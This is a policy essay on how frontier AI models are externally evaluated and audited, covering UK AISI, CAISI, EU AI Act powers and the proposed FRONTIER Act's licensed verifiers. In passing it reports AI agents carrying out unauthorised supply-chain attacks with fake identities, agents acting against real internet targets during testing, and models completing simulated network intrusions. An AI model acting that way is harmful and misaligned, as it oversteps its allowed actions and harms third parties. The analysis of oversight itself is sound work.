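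Evaluators can also put a developer's secrets at risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up substantial charges on it. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit what evaluators can take away.

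This is very little evidence. It consists of an undisclosed funder, a faulty test environment and two security scares, and none of these shows an evaluator skimping on a safety review or softening a finding. But nobody rechecks these reviews, and most of the underlying material is confidential, so the public record might look much the same if evaluators often cut corners.

### The White House accord

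The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September, turned the practice of a few developers into a shared pledge. Its signatories, including Anthropic, promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. A committee of independent directors at each company is supposed to oversee the findings and the response. In December, six signatories set a deadline for part of this pledge by agreeing to hire an auditor by the end of the month.

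The accord does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might give a team of specialists months inside the company, while another might hire the firm that designed its safety controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable result.

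Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would probably gain from the minimum qualifications she recommends, but she is right about the omission. She also usefully distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance firms, which are used to checking controls and records. Neither can do the whole job. The accord's phrase "auditors or evaluators" appears to let a developer choose whichever kind is less likely to find its weaknesses.

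### The industry's case for keeping it voluntary

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has supported outside assessment as a supplement to developers' own testing. In its 2025 work on third-party assessments, it broadly argued that outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test them by different methods and supply expertise the developer lacks. It also stressed that the methods are new and that sharing sensitive information carries risks. On this view, developers should use outside assessments where they add something, and a fixed requirement could be premature.

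Anthropic gives a related argument for deep access. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Trusted evaluators can examine the evidence in private and tell the public what they conclude.

There are good reasons to keep outside evaluation voluntary. Developers may tell more to evaluators they have invited, as issuers perhaps did with the rating agencies they paid. A law passed in 2024 might have required the short pre-release tests that were normal then, and evaluators might never have reached the monitoring systems that METR and Redwood attacked this year. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A legal right of access would not provide either of them.

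These arguments support letting evaluators choose their methods, but they do not show that developers should choose the evaluators or decide whether to have any. A government could require every frontier developer to admit an approved evaluator and still let the evaluator decide how to investigate. METR says it did not design the four-company exercise to provide robust accountability. The participating companies had volunteered, and METR's list of past partners does not include xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

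## Government bodies that test frontier models themselves

xAI, which is missing from METR's list of partners, agreed in May to let the US government test its models before release. Britain, the United States and the European Union now all have public bodies that can evaluate frontier models. Salaried public testers have less to gain from shirking or lenient reporting than private auditors do. But governments pay much less than developers do, and the British and American bodies can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

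### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is a research body with no regulatory powers, so it can't demand access to a model or block a release. In about its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its testing team was the largest of any government-backed AI body, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

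In 2025 the institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The institute advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service. But the top of that range is about $195,000, while Anthropic was advertising research jobs at more than $300,000 plus shares.

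### Testing two OpenAI models on a hardened network

AISI tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no weakness planted for models to find.

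Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no network account. It had to take control of the Windows systems in the research division by recovering a scrambled version of the administrator's password. It received no help beyond that objective.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
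| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. The figure for GPT-6 Astra excludes unfinished runs, so its true success rate could be lower if the model got stuck in some of them.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the long list of caveats AISI published about the result. The models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was also off, because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. But the models might have been more dangerous with a larger budget, better tools or a human guide.

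A private firm could have done this work, and one did some of it. But an auditor under an ordinary contract seems less likely to have built a new range. An auditor hired to run the April range could have kept running it and truthfully reporting the results, even after the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. AISI instead spent five months building a replacement, which few developers would pay an auditor to do.

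The result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, so it doesn't show whether AISI will contradict a developer. A report from September is better evidence of AISI's candour. In 29.2% of simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, tampering with software that other people rely on. It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI added that earlier OpenAI models had done this less often (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still gave the institute early access to its next model six weeks later.

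AISI had that model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November. A typical run takes 15 hours, so four days left very little time to pursue an odd result. OpenAI published its own safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, and AISI published its report on 1 December. AISI could not have delayed the launch, even if it had shared all its findings with OpenAI before then.

The developer also decides which version the institute tests. AISI published its pre-release results for Mythos Preview in the spring. It then received a newer version, which did better and was the first model to complete both of the ranges then in use. Anyone who relied on the first test would have underestimated the model.

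### The institute's own accident

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. The institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. The institute published its account a week later.

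This closely resembles the incidents at Anthropic's outside testing partner, except that AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Public testers can therefore be just as careless with dangerous AI systems as private ones. A government also can't easily punish its only testing institute by taking away its licence. AISI did at least disclose the problem quickly.

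A public tester can also get lawmakers' attention. On 29 November, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*) and also published it.

### CAISI and the unpublished framework

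The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. On 5 May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary, so a change in political priorities can change what it tests for.

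An executive order followed on 2 June, encouraging developers to give the government 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order tells agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' abilities and lets the National Security Agency decide which models are advanced enough to count. It also forbids agencies to require a licence for AI products.

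Officials finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House called them in for a briefing, and Semafor pointed out that a company without an invitation might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. In September, 28 advocacy groups with very different politics, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). They accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench them, and that Congress can't legislate sensibly without seeing it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

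Government bodies have good reason to keep their tests secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. But this doesn't justify hiding who must be tested, how long testing takes or what happens to a model that does badly, since knowing those rules would not help anybody cheat.

Secrecy also lets a government choose which results to publish. One of CAISI's best-known public evaluations, from September 2025, found that the Chinese company DeepSeek's models were weaker and less secure than American ones. That finding may well have been right, but if a government publishes bad news mainly about foreign competitors, the public can get too favorable a picture of domestic models even when every tester is honest. Investors were misled in a similar way when issuers published only their best ratings.

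### When a government can withdraw the model it tests

On 12 June, ten days after the order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) identifies the models as Fable and Mythos and says they returned with "the government in the loop". OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the United States now has licensing in practice.

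The government may have had good reason to act, because Mythos was unusually good at hacking and a tester that can't stop a dangerous release offers little protection. But outsiders can't check that reason against any published standard. The administration had also quarrelled publicly with Anthropic earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Even if this decision was entirely about safety, without a standard it is hard to tell such a decision from a punishment or a favour.

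Testing could suffer because the Commerce Department runs both CAISI and the export controls. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is showing the model's most alarming abilities to the department that can take it off the market. A cautious company might still comply, but offer a weaker version or keep its staff from volunteering information. CAISI's staff may also find it harder to judge a model candidly when they know which answer the White House wants.

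Separating the testers from the officials who make decisions and publishing the grounds for withdrawing a model would both help. Congress could write those grounds into law, and H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, includes its own emergency powers.

### The EU's powers in reserve

The EU has gone furthest in giving public testers a legal right of access. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying with the Act. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for access to the source code.

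A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. These powers began to apply only in August 2026, so they have very little track record.

Routine testing remains private. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they are complying with the Act. It requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, in addition to doing their own tests, with two exceptions:

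- The new model is similar to one that the developer has already shown to be safe enough.
- The developer has searched for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and has found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

The second exception is understandable when so few people can do the work, but a developer could also fail to find evaluators because it offered poor terms. The Code forbids developers from retaliating against evaluators for publishing their findings, subject to some conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

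Together, the Act and the Code resemble a system in which developers pay their own auditors and the AI Office may repeat the auditors' tests. This could work well if developers believe the office might do so. But the office relies partly on outside expertise, and METR, which already has a contract with it, also evaluates models for developers. With so few experts available, the office could end up asking an organisation to check its own work or that of a close colleague.

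### Which audits Stein and colleagues would give to government

Of the nine auditing systems that Stein and colleagues compared, eight were American: aircraft certification, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth was the EU's regime for large online platforms. The researchers scored each system on seven criteria:

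| Criterion | How they measured it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of technical standards and share still being written |
| Possible harm to others | Ratings in Britain's National Risk Register |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years |
| Market size and concentration | Revenue and how few firms earn it |
| Cost of verification | How intrusive an audit has to be |
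| Sensitivity of information | Government secrecy classifications |
| Rarity of the skills | Auditors' salaries |

Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, and there were few firms. Radio devices are at the other extreme, because there are far too many for officials to test and a faulty one usually does little harm.

From this they derive three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first asks whether the audit is critical. If it is, the auditor should be a public body or one appointed by a public body, and they would let the audited company choose only where the risk is well understood and the test is standardised. The government then asks who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them efficiently. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits both answers. For AI, this means officials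 would run the tests that need special tools or a view of a model's inner workings, and supervised private firms would run most of the rest.

This division is close to what the theory of contracting out would recommend, since government keeps the work that is hardest to specify in a contract. The evidence for it is thinner than the scoring suggests. Stein and colleagues assumed that a regime works when the auditor's characteristics suit the industry's and did not measure results, so the study can't show that governments chose well. Google News results are also a crude measure of what the public cares about.

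They estimate that a public body in a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen auditors on a single threat. That seems plausible. If a dozen people studied each of four threats at each of five developers, the government would need 240 people (the numbers of threats and developers are invented). In 2025, AISI had fewer than half that many technical staff, and they also do general research.

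### Pay, capture and permission

Hiring those people may be the hardest part. Stein and colleagues put a nuclear cybersecurity analyst's pay at about $122,000, which a government can match, but frontier developers pay more than a government can. The comparison with nuclear power therefore makes public testing of AI look easier than it is. In the US, a federal programme to recruit technical talent had hired only ten people by late May, about five months after its launch. AISI's size shows that some experts will accept lower pay for interesting public work. But if they leave after a year or two, AISI could lose skill, as aircraft regulators seem to have done, even though its staff still do the tests themselves.

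Public testers may also depend on developers for more than access. Britain is setting up a national AI biosecurity lab with £100 million of public money, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together provide up to £200 million in resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). The lab is separate from AISI, but its officials could come to rely on the companies whose models create some of the danger. AISI itself has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and its parent department also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. METR, by contrast, accepts no money from developers. Stein and colleagues attribute public bodies' independence to public scrutiny, but that scrutiny doesn't work well if the public can't see what those bodies do.

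Access is the clearest weakness. In 2024 Politico reported that most of the developers that had promised Britain early access to their models had not yet provided it. They have since become more cooperative, but they can still stop. Cooperating can also hurt a company's reputation. The December report covered only OpenAI's models, so the headlines about hacking named OpenAI and not its competitors, whose models may be equally capable. AISI expects to test other companies' models, and legally requiring all of them to take part would remove this disadvantage of going first.

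AISI does not need permission, however, to test models that anyone can download. It found that two Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government without access to closed models could therefore still measure many of their dangers by testing downloadable ones, but only months after the public had been exposed to those dangers.

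## The FRONTIER Act: licensed auditors hired by the developer

An auditor hired under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have a legal right to a developer's records, staff and systems, whereas Britain's AISI has to ask developers before testing an unreleased model. A very large developer that refused an auditor access could be fined up to $1 million a day. But each developer would choose its own auditor. The sponsors try to make up for this by licensing auditors, having them report directly to the government and penalising bad ones. Nearly all of these safeguards would depend on a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

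### From a 269-page draft to a stalled bill

The audits began as part of a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in early June. The draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* calls this a dramatic expansion of an audit requirement that the Illinois legislature had just passed. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in law and put it in charge of developing standards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

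The draft drew quick opposition, partly because it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

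The sponsors then spent seven weeks revising the parts that concerned the Commerce Department. They narrowed the effect on state law and sharpened the audit provisions, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. But the July bill dropped the three-year limit, so it would permanently stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers over catastrophic risks. It also omits any mention of CAISI and gives the licensing and rule-making to the Under Secretary.

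Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. The House referred it the same day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by early September. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee vote that month. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing models.

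By late November Congress still had no consensus bill, and committees were arguing over which of them should lead, according to a New York Times report cited in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026). The article adds that Trahan and Obernolte have released a revised outline. H.R. 9925 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January. The sponsors could introduce it again, so the July text is still the best guide to what they want.

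OpenAI endorsed the bill's audits in September, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment, according to CBS News. Public Knowledge, a technology policy advocacy group, has endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

### Following a framework and having a good one

The bill contains two duties. The first applies to "large" frontier developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and earned more than $50 million. They must publish a framework for measuring and reducing catastrophic risks, and each year they must hire a third party to check whether they followed it.

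The second duty applies only to "very large" developers, which have spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period. They must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO judges whether the framework and the company's practice under it are good enough.

A contract can specify most of the yearly audit. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model helps with biological weapons before releasing it, and to have a named executive sign off on the results. An auditor can check that the test came before the release and that the executive signed, and a second auditor would probably reach the same answer. The auditor must still judge whether the company "substantially" complied and whether the senior staff in charge have enough power.

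Because the developer writes the framework, it could pass every yearly audit by promising very little, or by weakening a promise and publishing a justification within 30 days. The Under Secretary would limit this by setting minimum requirements, and the IVO would provide a second check by assessing whether the promises were adequate.

An IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from the model helping someone make a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

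On the simplest reading, the IVO multiplies the probability of a disaster by its cost and compares the result with the benefits. In an invented example, a model should bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion:

| IVO's estimate of the chance of disaster | Expected harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | Acceptable |
| 4% | $40 billion | Acceptable |
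| 10% | $100 billion | Not acceptable |

No contract could settle which row is right. Even METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Two honest IVOs could easily differ by a factor of ten, and a lazy or lenient one could defend whichever number it preferred.

The benefits are just as uncertain. The bill does not define them, so it is unclear whether the developer's own profits count. The developer also knows the most about the benefits and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. An IVO could describe a model's dangers accurately and still please its client by accepting a generous forecast of the benefits, and nobody could easily prove that it had lied.

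The standard is also weak. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 4% to 1%. It would prevent $30 billion of expected harm, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. The bill's definition would not require it, because the benefits already exceed the risk without it. The definition compares only total benefits with total risk, though regulations could perhaps require more.

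### How an assessment would run

The process in the bill has five steps:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan that describes its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new models. The Under Secretary decides whether the plan is adequate and whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry.
2. A very large developer retains one of the licensed IVOs.
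3. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether the plan is good enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the Under Secretary its response, including the IVO's opinion.

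The IVO must report again within seven days if it concludes that an earlier finding no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model for up to 45 days, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a formal finding. The bill would make this the only way for the government to restrict a model on these grounds. If it had been law in June, officials probably could not have used export controls as they did without publishing a reason.

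Neither the seven-day nor the 72-hour deadline does much to prevent shirking, because both start only when the IVO reaches a conclusion. An IVO that stops investigating between reports will reach no conclusions, so neither deadline will start.

A developer must have an IVO but can release a model without a favourable verdict from it. The developer may even release the model before the IVO has assessed it, and no clause expressly requires it to follow the IVO's recommendations. This weakens the assessment as a protection, but may also make the IVO more honest. Bond issuers wanted high ratings partly because regulations rewarded them. A developer that can release its model anyway has less to gain from a lenient report, although a bad one could still frighten customers, attract lawsuits or lead to an emergency order.

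The assessments would also start late. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first licence followed three months later, developers would have until September 2028 to retain an IVO, and the IVO's first report might not arrive until March 2029. The duty to retain an IVO would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

### Choosing and paying the auditor

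The main clauses would affect shirking and lenient reporting differently:

| Clause | Effect on shirking | Effect on lenient reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the IVO | Encourages it | Encourages it |
| Limits on financial ties and pay (yearly auditor only) | None | Reduces it slightly |
| Conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs | None | Depends on the regulations |
| Report goes to government and developer together | None | Reduces it |
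| Government can order repeat assessments | Reduces it if orders are common | Reduces it if orders are common |
| Revocation of licences | Reduces it if the threat is credible | Reduces it if the threat is credible |
| Immunity from lawsuits | Removes a deterrent | Removes a deterrent, except in extreme cases |
| Yearly report on the market for IVOs | None directly | None directly |

The rules explicitly bar a developer from hiring a yearly auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the payment depend on the result, for example by offering an extra $1 million for a clean audit. The developer could still hire a different auditor the following year. That freedom to switch was enough to make Chile's car inspectors lenient, even though their fees did not depend on the result.

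The bill does not define "financial interest." The term clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers a commercial partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

The bill sets no equivalent rules for IVOs, even though their work leaves more room for leniency. It does not forbid an IVO to own shares in its client or to accept a bonus for a favourable report. Instead, the Under Secretary must write conflict-of-interest rules within 180 days that ensure "adequate independence" from the AI industry, and IVOs must report where their money comes from. Those rules could be stricter or weaker than the ones for yearly auditors, and a later Under Secretary could relax them without Congress's approval.

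It is unclear how an IVO could be independent of the industry when its only clients are a handful of AI companies. A strict Under Secretary might limit how much of an IVO's income could come from one developer, but there are perhaps six very large developers, and an IVO with two clients would typically depend on each for half of its fees. The bill does not require developers to pay, so an IVO could avoid the problem by relying on donations, as METR does, but donors seem unlikely to fund the whole system.

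The bill also does not address dismissal. A developer could replace its IVO after a harsh report without giving a reason or telling the Under Secretary in advance. The bill does not leave the choice of auditor to independent directors, as Sarbanes-Oxley does for company accounts. This may be the easiest gap in the bill to close. Regulations could require a minimum term or make a developer explain a dismissal, and either would help.

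### Reports and repeat assessments

Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time is one of the bill's better ideas. The developer could redact the public version but not the government's, and it would have no veto like the one Anthropic held over some of METR's reviews. However, the bill doesn't prevent an IVO from showing the developer a draft first. Drafts help to correct mistakes, but they also let the developer ask for gentler wording before any official has seen the original.

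The public might still learn little, because developers could redact anything that reveals their "risk-prevention mechanisms", and an IVO's report would be almost entirely about those mechanisms. The full reports would also be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The Under Secretary could review a redaction if officials complained that it was too broad.

The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. This clause comes close to Gujarat's back-checks, and it could expose shirking and leniency alike. But it leaves out most of what made them work:

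- **Frequency.** Gujarat's checkers repeated a random 20% of readings. The bill sets no minimum, so an Under Secretary could go years without ordering a single repeat.
- **Choice of checker.** The order can go to the developer, which would then presumably pick the second IVO as well. Nothing stops the original IVO from checking its own work.
- **Payment.** The bill does not settle who pays for the repeat, and an IVO that hopes to win the developer as a client has little reason to embarrass it.

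A determined Under Secretary could get around all three by picking reports at random and sending a different IVO each time. The IVOs might still go easy on one another, as the big accounting firms seem to have done before Enron collapsed.

An IVO would also have to keep the materials that support its report for five years and give them to government staff on request. The board that inspects company auditors has a similar power and a fixed schedule for using it, but the bill sets no schedule for the Under Secretary. The bill also provides little money for this work. It lets the Under Secretary charge developers for the cost of registering them, but not for supervising IVOs.

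Germer calls the bill "a meaningful step forward", but the five-year rule only partly meets Germer's demand for records made at the time. The rule would preserve whatever an IVO chose to write down but does not require automatic logs of the tests.

### When an IVO could lose its licence

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after making any of several findings. Two are fairly easy to check: the IVO's plan was misleading, or the IVO failed to follow it in a way that seriously impaired its work. A third, more unusual finding is that new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. This would discourage an IVO from running the same test long after every strong model could pass it, but only if the government noticed the problem.

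Most importantly, an IVO loses its licence if a model it verified fails to achieve acceptable levels of mitigation. It can keep the licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution, which the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that never looked for the problem, or found it and left it out of the report, would not have this defence, so the clause is aimed at both shirking and leniency.

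It might also encourage IVOs to warn about everything. An IVO could list fifty possible weaknesses in each report so that one of them would match any later disaster. The bill discourages this a little, because the IVO must also have recommended a solution that would have worked. Developers would avoid an IVO that issued too many warnings, but they might also avoid one that issued good warnings.

The harder problem is that failures may never become visible. Suppose an IVO approves a model that a careful assessment would have rejected, and the model has a 2% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that nothing happens in five years is about 90%. Even if the IVO had approved four such models, it would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no catastrophe in that time, assuming the risks are independent. If its licence is worth $20 million, a 2% yearly chance of losing it is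 an expected loss of only $400,000 a year, far less than a large client would pay.

The Under Secretary can act before a catastrophe happens, because the test is whether the safeguards were adequate. A repeat assessment could show that they were inadequate. But the Under Secretary would then have to choose between two experts' opinions, and the first IVO could say that it had merely estimated the risk differently.

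Even a catastrophe might not prove that an IVO had misjudged a model. In the earlier example, a model with a 4% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster met the standard. If the disaster happened, the model's IVO could argue that the risk had been acceptable and the outcome was bad luck.

The threat of revocation is also less credible when there are few IVOs. Suppose three IVOs serve two developers each. If the Under Secretary revoked one licence, two of the largest AI companies would be breaking the law until they found a replacement. If the two remaining IVOs took on one developer each, their workloads would rise by 50%. They would probably hire staff from the IVO that lost its licence, so the same people might soon be auditing the same developer again. After Andersen's collapse, American prosecutors seemed reluctant to destroy another large accounting firm. In 2005 they settled a serious tax-shelter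 case against KPMG instead of indicting it.

The bill itself provides no smaller penalty for an IVO. Developers that break the rules face fines of up to $1 million a day, but these fines do not apply to an IVO that knowingly misrepresents its findings. The regulations could add lesser measures, such as mandatory corrective action. Without them, an Under Secretary who discovered moderately bad work would have to either end the IVO's business or decide that the evidence was too weak to act on.

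Having more IVOs would make it easier to revoke one's licence, and the bill favours a larger market. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs there are, what keeps others out and whether they are independent. But competition made garages and rating agencies more lenient when their customers could choose among them. A government that lets developers choose their IVO therefore faces a trade-off, because it is hard to punish an IVO when there are few others, but a larger number may compete by being lenient. The GAO might eventually document this problem, although its first report would be due before most IVOs had finished an assessment.

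### Immunity from lawsuits

An IVO would be immune from lawsuits over any catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. In those cases, the victims would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, and could not demand the IVO's documents until a court had considered its request to dismiss the case.

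The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects the makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. To meet it, an IVO must have acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and ignored an obvious risk that would probably outweigh any benefit. Shirking would almost never qualify, and most lenient reports wouldn't either, since an IVO that calls a serious flaw minor can usually claim to have believed it. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO at all, because the exception does not cover property.

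There is a reasonable case for giving IVOs some immunity. A catastrophe under the bill can cost more than $1 billion, which is probably far more than even a well-funded evaluator like METR could pay. One lawsuit could destroy such an organisation, so few would want a licence without protection. Liability would also deter a small IVO less than it seems, since the IVO could lose only what it had. Victims could still sue the developer, which has far more money and gets no immunity under the bill.

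But the immunity is broader than this argument requires. A large consulting firm could afford to pay damages, and Congress could cap damages for all IVOs, for instance at ten times the fee. That would penalize careless IVOs without threatening to bankrupt them over a single mistake.

An IVO is also immune as a matter of law if it followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations. This gives it a good reason to do what the government has written down, but it has no comparable reason to try a new attack or spend a week investigating an odd result.

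The immunity covers claims that arise from a catastrophe, so it would not obviously protect an IVO from a developer that sued over sales lost to a mistaken warning. An IVO's lawyers might then consider a false alarm riskier than a missed flaw. The contract could rule out such claims, but only if the developer agreed.

### The sponsors' case and the critics' replies

The sponsors emphasise that the bill is narrow and uniform. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promises developers clear rules and Trahan promises a single national standard. Scott Franklin, another sponsor, stresses that the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves start-ups alone. Subramanyam called it "not perfect" but thought it could pass.

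Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, makes the best case for licensing IVOs. It argues that Congress should set one public standard and let competing organisations improve their methods for testing against it. The government could then revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, similarly praises the bill in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* for licensing assessors instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

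Fathom is right that a law should not fix the tests, because models change too fast. It is less clear that competition would improve the methods as Fathom hopes. Firms usually compete to give customers what they want, and the customers here are developers, who may want a quick assessment more than a better one. The licence partly corrects this, because an IVO must also satisfy the Under Secretary that its methods are keeping up. Fathom's argument therefore depends on a government office that can recognise good methods, but the bill does not create a government team to test models.

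Critics object most to how much the bill leaves to developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the bill improves on the June draft but still needs major changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). ARI points out that a developer would do its own cost-benefit analysis before releasing a dangerous model, despite having a strong incentive to release it. ARI credits the sponsors for the emergency powers, but those powers require an imminent risk, and an IVO might not reach its verdict until months after the release.

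A defender could reply that making developers wait for an IVO's approval would turn private auditors into licensing authorities, and that developers would then press them much harder for a favourable answer. The history of credit ratings supports this, but it is a stronger argument against letting the developer choose the IVO than against requiring approval. An auditor that the developer could not choose or dismiss would be easier to trust with a veto.

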